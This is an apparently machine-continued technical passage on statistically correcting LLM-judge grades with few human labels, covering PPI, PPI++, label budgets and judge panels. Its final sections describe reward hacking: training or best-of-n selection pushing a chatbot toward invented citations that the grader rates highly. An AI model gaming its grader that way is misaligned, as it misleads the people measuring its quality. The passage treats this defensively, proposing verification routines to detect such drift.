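Picking answers to check by their machine grade distorts the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the team checks 50 answers that the grader passed and 50 that it failed. About 58 of the 100 are acceptable, including 46 that the grader passed, so the team estimates a sensitivity of 79% instead of 90% and a specificity of 90% instead of 80%. With these estimates, the formula gives a corrected rate of about 87%, when the true rate is 71.4%.

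The estimates are wrong because the sample contains too many failed answers. Since 7,000 answers passed and 3,000 failed, each checked answer that passed should count as 140 answers and each one that failed as 60. These weights correct the estimates.

A very small verified set can also make the interval far too narrow. If the grader is right about all 10 unacceptable answers, the estimated specificity is 100% and its estimated variance is zero. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group before calculating the interval. The estimated specificity then becomes 11/12, or 92%, and its estimated variance is above zero.

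### Starting from the human average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. It takes the grader's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and machine on the verified ones:

PPI estimate = machine average on all answers + (human average − machine average on the verified answers).

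Suppose people accept 71 of 100 randomly chosen answers and the grader passes 69 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate is 2 points too low on this sample, so PPI raises the grader's overall pass rate from 70% to 72%.

The same calculation can start from the human labels. People accepted 71%, but the grader passed only 69% of these answers compared with 70% of all answers. The sample therefore seems to be slightly worse than average, and PPI adds the missing point to the 71%. How much to add should depend on how well the grades track human judgment. PPI++, the tuned version, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

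PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (machine average on all answers − machine average on the verified answers).

With λ = 0 this is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is PPI. The best value is the covariance of human and machine grades divided by the variance of the machine grades, if there are far more machine grades than human labels. In the example it is 0.68, which gives an estimate of 71.7%. With the best λ, the variance is

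σ²(1 − ρ²)/n,

where n is now the number of human labels, σ² is their variance and ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades. The n human labels are therefore worth n/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. In the example ρ² is 0.48, so 100 labels are worth about 191.

The table gives the standard error of each method with 100 human labels, unlimited machine grades and a true pass rate of 71.4%.

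| Use of the 100 human labels | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average alone | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction, 50 of each kind | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| The same correction, random draw | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| PPI, random draw | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| PPI++ with the best λ, random draw | 0.033 | 0.021 |

With the weaker grader, the sensitivity and specificity correction is worse than using no grader at all, while PPI++ is clearly better. Both methods have the same grades and human labels, but the correction uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It does not use the direct evidence about the pass rate, which is that about 71 of the 100 randomly chosen answers were acceptable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that with large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the correction.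 It also proves that, for pass/fail grades, PPI++ with the best λ matches an estimator built with efficient estimation theory.

The correction based on sensitivity and specificity has an advantage over PPI when the verified answers come from a different dataset. Suppose the team reuses an old verified set in which only half of the answers are acceptable. The grader passes 55% of that set, so it looks 5 points too generous, and PPI lowers the new rate from 70% to 65%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity still gives 71.4%, because those two rates don't depend on the share of acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the acceptable share of the verified set ranged from 25% to 75% and the true rate was always 50%.

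This only works if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the old and new answers. If it passes long bad answers more often than short ones, and the new chatbot writes longer answers, the specificity measured on the old answers will be wrong for the new ones. In such cases, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers, which takes more verified labels. A team that can draw a fresh random sample from the answers it wants to measure should do that and use PPI or PPI++.

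PPI is also simpler for scores with more than two levels if the team only wants the average score. It can estimate that average from the differences between human and machine scores, whereas correcting six review grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", takes a transition matrix with 30 free entries. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers, and the raw grades put 312 of them in "weak accept" when the true number was 250. A correction with 200 verified papers gave 265.

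### When the verified set is too small to tune PPI++

The table assumes that the team knows the best λ, but the team has to estimate it from the same few labels. With unlimited labels, PPI++ can never do worse than the human average, because λ goes to zero when the grader is useless. With few labels, a useless grader can seem helpful by chance, and the adjustment then adds noise.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate how large this effect is. If human and machine scores follow a joint normal distribution and machine grades are unlimited, PPI++ beats the human average only when the correlation is greater than

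1/√(n − 2),

where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.33 with 11 labels and 0.1 with 102.

Using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the average causes another problem, because the usual variance formula assumes that λ was fixed in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that this formula always gives a smaller value than the variance formula for the average of the human labels alone, even when the true error is larger. The reported interval will therefore look like an improvement however bad the grader is. In their test on protein data, AlphaFold's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

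Cross-fitting avoids this reuse. The team splits the labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. The estimate is then unbiased for any kind of data, but each λ comes from only half of the labels, and the threshold rises to

1/√(n/2 − 2).

The break-even correlation is 0.5 with 12 labels, 0.33 with 22 and 0.14 with 102. Cross-fitting needs twice as many labels to break even at any given correlation. With a useless grader and 20 labels, the cross-fitted estimate has 11% higher variance than the human average.

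Pass/fail grades and other real data don't follow a normal distribution, so the thresholds are only a guide. By these thresholds, PPI++ should help from 4 labels at a correlation of 0.81, or from 8 with cross-fitting, but in the protein experiment it took about 10 and 20 respectively. Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula for the cross-fitted version that holds for any distribution. In an illustration with pass/fail labels, PPI++ was best across the whole range of plausible graders at 50 labels, but no method was at 20.

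Arawjo's software for analysing AI evaluations does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. When there are few labels, it also pulls the estimated λ towards a more stable value. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By the variance formula, each human label is worth at most 1.67 labels used without the grader when ρ² is 0.4, and at most 1.25 when ρ² is 0.2.

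A team that measures the same chatbot every week can also calculate λ from last week's labels and apply it to this week's. It can then use all of this week's labels for the estimate, without using them to set λ as well.

### Working back from the precision needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way of choosing the number of labels. The team first calculates n*, the number of human ratings it would need without a grader. It then chooses N, the number of answers to grade by machine, and estimates R², the square of the correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the machine grades. The number n of human ratings that gives the same precision satisfies

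1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)].

Solving for n gives

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² n*/N).

As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and n approaches n*(1 − R²). Adding more machine grades cannot reduce n below this limit. The table shows how many human ratings, combined with machine grades, match the precision of 200 human ratings alone.

| R² | 400 machine grades | 2,000 machine grades | Unlimited machine grades |
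|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

At an R² of 0.7, going from 400 machine grades to 2,000 saves 28 human ratings, but going beyond 2,000 saves at most 5 more, however many are added. At an R² of 0.2, adding machine grades saves few human ratings.

In the running example, suppose the company wants a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence. With human labels alone, it would need 314. The grader has an R² of 0.48, so with 10,000 machine grades the company needs 167 human labels.

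An R² of 0.7 is a high standard for pass/fail grades. If half of the answers are acceptable, it requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 92%. A grader's R² also changes with the share of acceptable answers, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, R² is 0.48 when 71.4% of answers are acceptable but only 0.20 when 95% are. Agreement between human and machine grades rises from 87% to 89.5%, so a team that looked only at agreement would conclude that the grader had become more useful, even though the saving in human labels had fallen from 48% to 20%.

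### Different kinds of answer and the risk of a small pilot

Graders are often reliable on some kinds of questions and unreliable on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It makes sense to collect more human ratings where the grader is weaker.

Kim works through a case with 1,000 machine grades, half for an easier type of item with an R² of 0.8 and half for a harder type with an R² of 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94, with 33 for the easier type and 61 for the harder one. If both types have the same variance, the best number of ratings for each is proportional to its size times √(1 − R²). Sampling both types at the same rate would take about 101, only 7 more. A badly chosen split can take far more, since 150 ratings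 of the easier type and 45 of the harder one, 195 in total, reach about the same precision.

In the cases Kim tried, unequal sampling saved up to 12.9% when the two values of R² were 0.8 and 0.1, and just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3. Unequal sampling also requires the team to weight the ratings afterwards, as in the earlier example of answers chosen by grade. Equal rates are a reasonable choice unless the grader is known to be very uneven.

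R² matters most in Kim's formula and is also the hardest number to know in advance. Suppose the true R² is 0.48 and a team estimates it from a pilot of 20 answers. A standard approximation for correlations gives a 95% range from about 0.13 to 0.75. If the pilot estimate is 0.75, the team will plan for about 50 human ratings, expecting the precision of 200. With the true R², those 50 give the precision of only about 95, so the margin of error will be almost one and a half times as wide as planned. A pilot of 100 narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.61.

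Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or trying several plausible values. With the pilot of 100, planning with an R² of 0.33 would call for about 134 human ratings. The pilot's ratings can count towards that total if the team drew them at random from the same answers.

The R² from a pilot is also too high if the team used the pilot's labels to choose the grader's instructions, just as the score on a trusted set is too high for settings chosen on that set. Arawjo notes that evaluation tools rarely separate the labels used to adjust a grader from those used to check it. Reusing the labels also undermines the correction, because the grader's errors on those answers are no longer typical of its errors on the rest.

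Choosing which answers to label next based on earlier results also needs care. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most *prediction-powered* methods assume the choice of items doesn't depend on the preferences people have already expressed. Newer versions allow this dependence, but the formulas above don't.

### How much machine grades have added in practice

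von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, tested how far machine grades could stretch 200 human labels. They studied systems that search a collection of documents and then have a language model answer from what they find. In this test the answers came from Apertus, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the questions required combining information from two documents. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, and a Bayesian model estimated its error rates and the systems' success rates together.

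| Machine-graded answers added | Interval width, correct answers | Average error, correct answers | Interval width, appropriate behaviour | Average error, appropriate behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 points | 2.3 points | 9.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 8.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 5,000 | 11.5 points | 2.3 points | 8.0 points | 1.7 points |

"Appropriate behaviour" means answering correctly when the search has found the necessary documents and declining to answer when it has not. Since an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the 5,000 machine grades narrowed the interval about as much as 35 extra human labels would have for correct answers, and about as much as 75 would have for appropriate behaviour. The average error hardly changed.

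The grader's error rates explain most of this. It passed 88% of Apertus's correct answers but also 43% of the incorrect ones. About 30% of the answers were correct, and the grader passed 57% overall. These rates give a ρ² of about 0.17, and the PPI++ formula predicts that 5,000 grades would narrow the interval by 9%. It actually narrowed by 8%. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. A newer one might do much better, but the formula would still apply.

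*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found modest gains when it tested several versions of PPI on R-Judge, a benchmark about risky behaviour by AI agents. The grader's raw average was wrong by about 13 points. The corrected intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from the human labels alone, and matching them without the grader would take roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many human labels. The narrowest intervals came from a version of PPI++ that grouped the items by field of application.

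Preferences between two good answers are harder to predict. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preference labels on Arena data. With only two equally common outcomes and balanced mistakes, ρ² would be 0.13, and each human label would be worth about 1.16 labels. Some of the disagreement arises because people's preferences also differ from one another. None of these methods can correct for that, since they all treat the human labels as the truth.

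### A grader no better than the model it grades

The saving in human labels is limited when the newest models are being tested. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² cannot exceed one half. Even unlimited machine grades can then reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most half. This limit applies to every method that gives an unbiased estimate from pass/fail grades.

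An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the grader judges 90% of its answers correctly, so both make the same number of mistakes. In the most favourable case, the grader fails every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are failing correct ones. It then fails 20% of the answers, but only half of those are wrong. The ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. As both accuracies rise together towards 100%, this value approaches 2 but never reaches it. If some of the grader's mistakes are passing wrong answers, the value is lower.

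Human labels are also needed most in this situation, because a grader that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a grader marks two-choice questions by comparing them with its own answers, which are right 80% of the time. Model A answers those same questions correctly, plus another 5%. Model B answers them correctly, plus another 10%. The grader marks the extra correct answers wrong and all their other answers right, so it gives A 95% and B 90%, when their true scores are 85% and 90%.

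Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that agrees with the truth on 95% of answers can still be biased by up to 5 points in either direction. If the bias runs in opposite directions for two models, their ranking is only guaranteed to be correct when their true scores are more than 10 points apart. Correcting each model's score with its own human labels removes the bias, but the precision of the corrected score then depends mostly on those labels.

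On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in human labels were usually smaller than the theoretical limit. The number of labels needed fell by more than half only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. A similar but slightly weaker limit holds when the grader scores on a continuous scale.

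The limit depends on how accurately the grader judges answers, which can differ from how well it answers questions itself. A grader that has an answer key, or that can run the program it is grading, may be far more accurate than the model it grades. For such tasks the saving can be much larger than a factor of two, and the team can calculate it with Kim's formula after measuring R².

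## How many human-verified labels are needed to correct individual grades

A grader's average can be accurate even when many of its grades are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But a company that wants to block bad answers before customers see them, or to train its chatbot on the good ones, has to correct individual grades. It needs a mapping from each grade to an estimate of the grade a person would have given. This mapping requires a value for every grade the grader can give, while correcting an average takes only one number.

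The grader from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, passed 7,000 of 10,000 answers, and about 6,429 of those were acceptable. A passed answer therefore has a 91.8% chance of being acceptable, and a failed one has a 23.8% chance. Estimating both chances to within 5 percentage points takes about 395 verified answers, 116 that passed and 279 that failed. Estimating the average to the same precision took 167.

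Even if the team knew both chances exactly, it couldn't tell which 571 of the 7,000 passed answers are bad, because a mapping that uses only the grade has to treat all answers with the same grade alike.

### From a constant shift to a full table

For a grader that gives scores from 1 to 5, the simplest mapping adds the same amount to every score. A straight line can also stretch the scale, which helps when the grader avoids extreme scores. Ordered logistic regression gives the probability of each human score, using one slope and four cut-offs between the five levels. Quantile matching aligns the distribution of the grader's scores with the distribution of human scores. If 20% of the grader's scores are 2 or lower, it replaces a 2 with the score that marks the lowest 20% of human scores. A full table has a separate entry for each possible score, or for each combination of scores when there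 are several graders.

| Mapping | What the verified labels determine | Number of quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Average gap between human and grader | 1 |
| Straight line | Intercept and slope | 2 |
| Quantile matching, five levels | Share of human scores at or below each level | 4, plus 4 for the grader's own scores |
| Ordered logistic regression, five levels | Slope and four cut-offs | 5 |
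| Full table, five yes-or-no graders | One value per combination | 32 |
| Full table, five graders with five-point scales | One value per combination | 3,125 |

As a standard approximation, fitting k parameters to n labels by least squares raises the average squared error by a fraction of roughly k/n. With 100 labels, that is 1% for a constant shift, 2% for a straight line and 32% for a table with 32 entries. The table is worth using only if its flexibility removes more error than fitting it adds.

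Quantile matching has a different weakness, which is that it corrects the overall mix of scores without testing whether the grader and people gave low scores to the same answers. Suppose the grader gives 100 verified answers 20 twos, 50 threes and 30 fours, while people give them 20 ones, 50 threes and 30 fives. Quantile matching turns each 2 into a 1 and each 4 into a 5, whereas a constant shift only adds 0.1 to every score. If the grades were unrelated to quality, quantile matching would still produce the right mix of scores, but its average error would be 1.48 points, compared with 1 point for giving every answer a 3. A team should therefore check that the grades track human scores before using this method.

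### How many labels one grader needs

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026), correcting grades with a straight line took no more than 100 labels. The data were 1,700 scored answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of language models' responses, with 200 kept for testing. GPT-4's scores stood in for human ones. Morandi created an artificial grader by distorting these scores so that they were about 0.7 points too low, with a bend that no straight line can undo.

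| Mapping | Average error, 100 labels | Average error, 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The first 100 labels halved the error, but another 1,400 barely reduced it further for the straight-line mapping. Over 50 repetitions, that mapping's error averaged 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500. The difference is close to the 1% that the k/n rule predicts, since 2% more squared error means about 1% more error. The neural network kept improving, but Morandi ran it only once, and much of what it learned was the artificial bend. With either 100 or 1,500 labels, both mappings brought the average score to within 0.08 of the correct value, so the extra labels mattered only for individual scores.

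Results with real human labels are similar. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted corrections with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels, drawing ten random samples of each size. They used six language models as graders and tested them on 2,780 BigGen Bench responses that people had rated on five levels and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Their method obtains the grader's probability for each possible score, condenses these probabilities into one number and uses that number to predict the human labels with an ordered logistic regression, so it estimates only five parameters on BigGen Bench and three on Chatbot Arena.

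The corrected grades consistently beat the raw ones on accuracy, log loss (which penalises confident mistakes) and calibration (whether outcomes given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time). A plain logistic regression on the grader's probabilities also beat the raw grades, but did clearly worse than the ordered version on BigGen Bench, possibly because it has to estimate about 20 parameters there. Putting verified examples in the grader's prompt worked poorly.

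Maia Polo and colleagues also found errors that can't be corrected using the grade alone. All six graders scored long answers lower than people did, so a long and a short answer with the same grade need different corrections. Adding length to the regression means estimating only one more quantity, but a team could think of dozens of such features. The researchers started with 47 and warn that they are hard to use with few labels.

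*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared more than a dozen mappings on five datasets with five-point scales, partly to find out how much labelled data is worth collecting. The main tests used four graders, and 30% of the data was kept for testing. For mappings fitted in one go, raising the labels from 10% to 100% of those available lowered the average error by only 4.3%. But the dataset sizes imply that 10% was already roughly 60 to 170 labels for each mapping, so the result agrees with Morandi's plateau but doesn't show that a handful of labels is enough.

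Stopping collection at 200 labels gave about the same error as using all the labels, and stopping at 100 made the error about 2% higher. Both limits did better than five rules for detecting when a mapping had stopped improving.

Quantile matching ranked first overall, cutting the median error from about 0.77 to 0.53 points and raising the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%. But no method reached the target error on BigGen Bench, whose scoring criteria change from question to question. Subasic and colleagues seem to have used the same target for all five datasets, so missing it may partly reflect how hard this dataset is. The result still suggests fitting a separate mapping for each kind of question, which would take about 400 labels for four kinds if each mapping needs about 100.

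### When a panel of graders repays its labels

Using several graders adds information, but a table with an entry for every combination of their grades has few verified labels per entry. Five yes-or-no graders make 32 combinations, so 100 verified labels average about 3 per combination.

The labels are also spread unevenly across the combinations of grades. Suppose each grader is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent and half of the answers are acceptable. The two unanimous combinations then get about 16 labels each, while each of the 20 three-to-two splits gets about 1.3 and has a 28% chance of getting none. About 8% of new answers will have a combination with no verified example, and most of these will be three-to-two splits, where the team most needs help.

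A weighted vote needs only six quantities, a weight for each of the five graders and a constant. A sixth yes-or-no grader adds one weight to the vote, but it doubles the number of entries in the table and the number of labels needed to fill them.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested when the full table has a lower error than simpler methods, such as averages and weighted votes. They used seven graders and four datasets, fitted the combinations with 20 to 800 labels, and averaged the results over 30 data splits. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of these the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table below gives the mean squared error at the smallest and largest numbers of labels.

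| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Full table | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| | 800 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.226 | 0.229 |
| | 300 | 0.203 | 0.186 |
| SummEval | 32 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| | 800 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Arena100K | 50 | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| | 400 | 0.233 | 0.232 |

Always predicting a 50% chance would score 0.25 on Arena100K, so neither approach learned much about people's preferences. With the largest label budgets, the best full tables used an average of 2.5 to 4.1 of the seven graders and did better than tables built from all seven.

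These sizes leave out the labels used to rank the graders and to choose between methods. On LLMBar, each of those steps used 100 labels, in addition to the 20 for fitting. Zhu, Xie and Rao suggest splitting a moderate budget 1:2:1 between ranking, fitting and choosing, so a team with 200 verified labels would fit its mapping with only 100 of them.

A full table works better than a weighted vote when the correct grade depends on the combination of the graders' verdicts. For example, no weighted vote can express the rule that an answer is acceptable only if an even number of graders pass it. One artificial dataset had a similar pattern across six graders. With 16 labels, 77% of new cases had a combination of verdicts that was missing from the labeled data. With 512 labels, no new case did, and the table's error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061. The real datasets showed little sign of such patterns,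 since adding terms for pairs of graders brought almost no improvement.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping even the weakest graders. A grader that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the team can reverse its verdicts. This holds when the team knows each grader's accuracy, but 20 labels are too few to reliably distinguish a grader that is right 40% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

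Li tested panels of 38 to 174 graders on four benchmarks. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the five most accurate graders needed more than 300. These numbers are hard to accept. On JudgeBench, the full panel was 74% accurate before calibration and had a log loss of 0.016 afterwards. Each prediction on the wrong side of 50% has a log loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 allows at most 2.3% of predictions to be wrong. Calibration would have had to correct about nine in ten of the panel's mistakes, which rescaling its combined score would not normally do. The correct response may nearly always have had the same code in the data, which the calibration step could learn without using the graders. The argument for keeping weak graders still holds, but the label counts are not a reliable guide to how many labels are needed.

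### Correcting a ranking with few human votes

Sometimes a team wants to correct a single score for each chatbot, computed from votes that compare two chatbots at a time. The usual model gives chatbot i a score s_i, and its chance of beating chatbot j depends only on s_i − s_j. Human votes alone can fail to produce a usable score, because the best-fitting score for a chatbot that has won all its comparisons is infinite. A chatbot that wins 80% of the time in the long run has a 51% chance of winning all of its first three comparisons and an 11% chance of winning all of its first ten.

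*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using patterns in the machine grades. The study collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 graders on three benchmarks, showing the responses in both orders. Comparing the two orders shows how much each grader favours whichever response comes first, so correcting that bias takes no human labels. The method then finds a few patterns in how the graders' scores vary, and uses the human votes only to decide how much of each pattern to include.

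With N chatbots, d patterns and n human votes, the expected excess loss is about (N − 1)/2n from human votes alone and d/2n with the patterns. For 20 chatbots and 3 patterns, the method needs about a sixth as many votes. If human preferences don't quite fit the patterns, however, an error Δ remains however many votes the team collects. The patterns are better only while

nΔ < (N − 1 − d)/2,

which is 8 in this example. With Δ = 0.01, human votes alone become the better choice after about 800. Cai and colleagues therefore let the data decide how much to rely on the machine grades. They report better use of scarce human labels, including in cases where human votes alone gave unstable or infinite scores.

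### Corrected grades as labels and rewards

A team can train a model on corrected grades in two main ways. The first is to use the grades as labels, so that each passed answer in the earlier example counts as 91.8% likely to be acceptable. The second is to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that score higher. In reinforcement learning, the grader is often a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score outputs.

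Many corrections that improve the scores do little to change which outputs get the highest rewards. Adding 0.7 to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, as does any mapping that always gives a higher corrected score to a higher grade. In the experiments by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation between grades and human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. To change the ranking, a correction needs information besides the grade, such as the answer's length or another grader's verdict. Mappings that use such information are more flexible and need more labels.

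None of the studies above trained a model on its corrected grades, so a plateau at 100 or 200 labels may not apply to rewards. Li's tests on RewardBench used mostly reward models as graders and varied the number of labels from 20 upwards, but they measured how well the panel predicted preferences, and they have the problem described above. The earlier proof for reweighting preference data assumes an unlimited trusted set. A team therefore has to measure for itself how output quality changes with the number of labels, for example by training with corrections fitted on 100, 200 and 400 labels and having people judge the outputs.

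### Why training makes an old verified set misleading

According to Morandi, a correction stays valid only if the verified items come from the same distribution as the items it will correct, and neither the grader nor the human raters change. Training a model against the grader breaks the first condition because it shifts the model's outputs towards whatever the grader scores highly.

Even choosing the best of several outputs has this effect. Suppose 0.2% of a chatbot's answers contain an invented citation that always earns the top grade. A verified set of 300 answers has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the company generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest grade, at least one of the 100 will contain an invented citation 18% of the time, so up to 18% of the answers it keeps could contain one, compared with 0.2% before.

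Training can make this worse. Suppose invented citations spread to 30% of the answers, all of them unacceptable but passed, while the other 70% are as good as before. The pass rate rises from 70% to 79%. Using the old chances that a passed or failed answer is acceptable (91.8% and 23.8%), the team would calculate that the acceptable share rose from 71.4% to 77.5%, when it actually fell to 50%.

The correction is accurate for the old answers, but only 57% of the new answers that passed are acceptable. Verifying more old answers would make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong for the new ones.

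Morandi suggests watching the slope of the straight-line correction and raising an alarm if there is more than a 5% chance that it is below 0.3. A slope that low means the grades barely follow human scores. But the alarm works only if the team keeps verifying new outputs, because the old labels always give the same slope.

### When to verify new outputs, and how many

A team should verify new outputs after every round of training, before releasing the model, and whenever someone changes the grader or its instructions. Between these checks, it can compare the combinations of grades in new, unlabelled outputs with those in the verified set, as Zhu, Xie and Rao point out. If a growing share of the new outputs have combinations with few or no verified examples, the set is going out of date. This comparison won't detect a new kind of output that gets a familiar combination, such as a pass from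 every grader.

The number of outputs to check depends on how rare an error the team wants to rule out. Finding no errors in 299 random outputs shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, by the earlier formula for missing a class. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free outputs. If the team wants to be able to make the 1% claim even after finding one error, it needs to check 473.

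Checking the highest-graded outputs is often a better use of labels than checking random ones, because the errors that training exploits become concentrated there. If an error affects 1% of all outputs and every case is in the top-graded tenth, it affects 10% of that tenth. A 95% chance of finding the error then requires checking 29 random outputs from that tenth, compared with 299 from the full set. Finding no errors in the top tenth doesn't rule out errors elsewhere, so the team also needs to check some outputs chosen at random from the full set.

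Small checks after every round are usually better than one large check at the start, because an error too rare to find at first may be common a few rounds later. Once invented citations appear in 30% of answers, a random sample of nine has a 96% chance of including one. A reasonable routine is to verify 88 outputs per round, with 59 chosen at random, enough to detect an error that appears in 5% of outputs, and 29 from the top-graded tenth. The checkers have to look up the citations, or they will pass the same answers as the grader.

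If a check finds such an error, the team should stop using the old correction. Refitting it on new outputs would give an unbiased estimate of how many passed answers are acceptable, but the refitted correction would still reward an invented citation as much as a real one. To stop training from favouring invented citations, the team has to change the grader, for example by having it look up each source, and then verify a new set.
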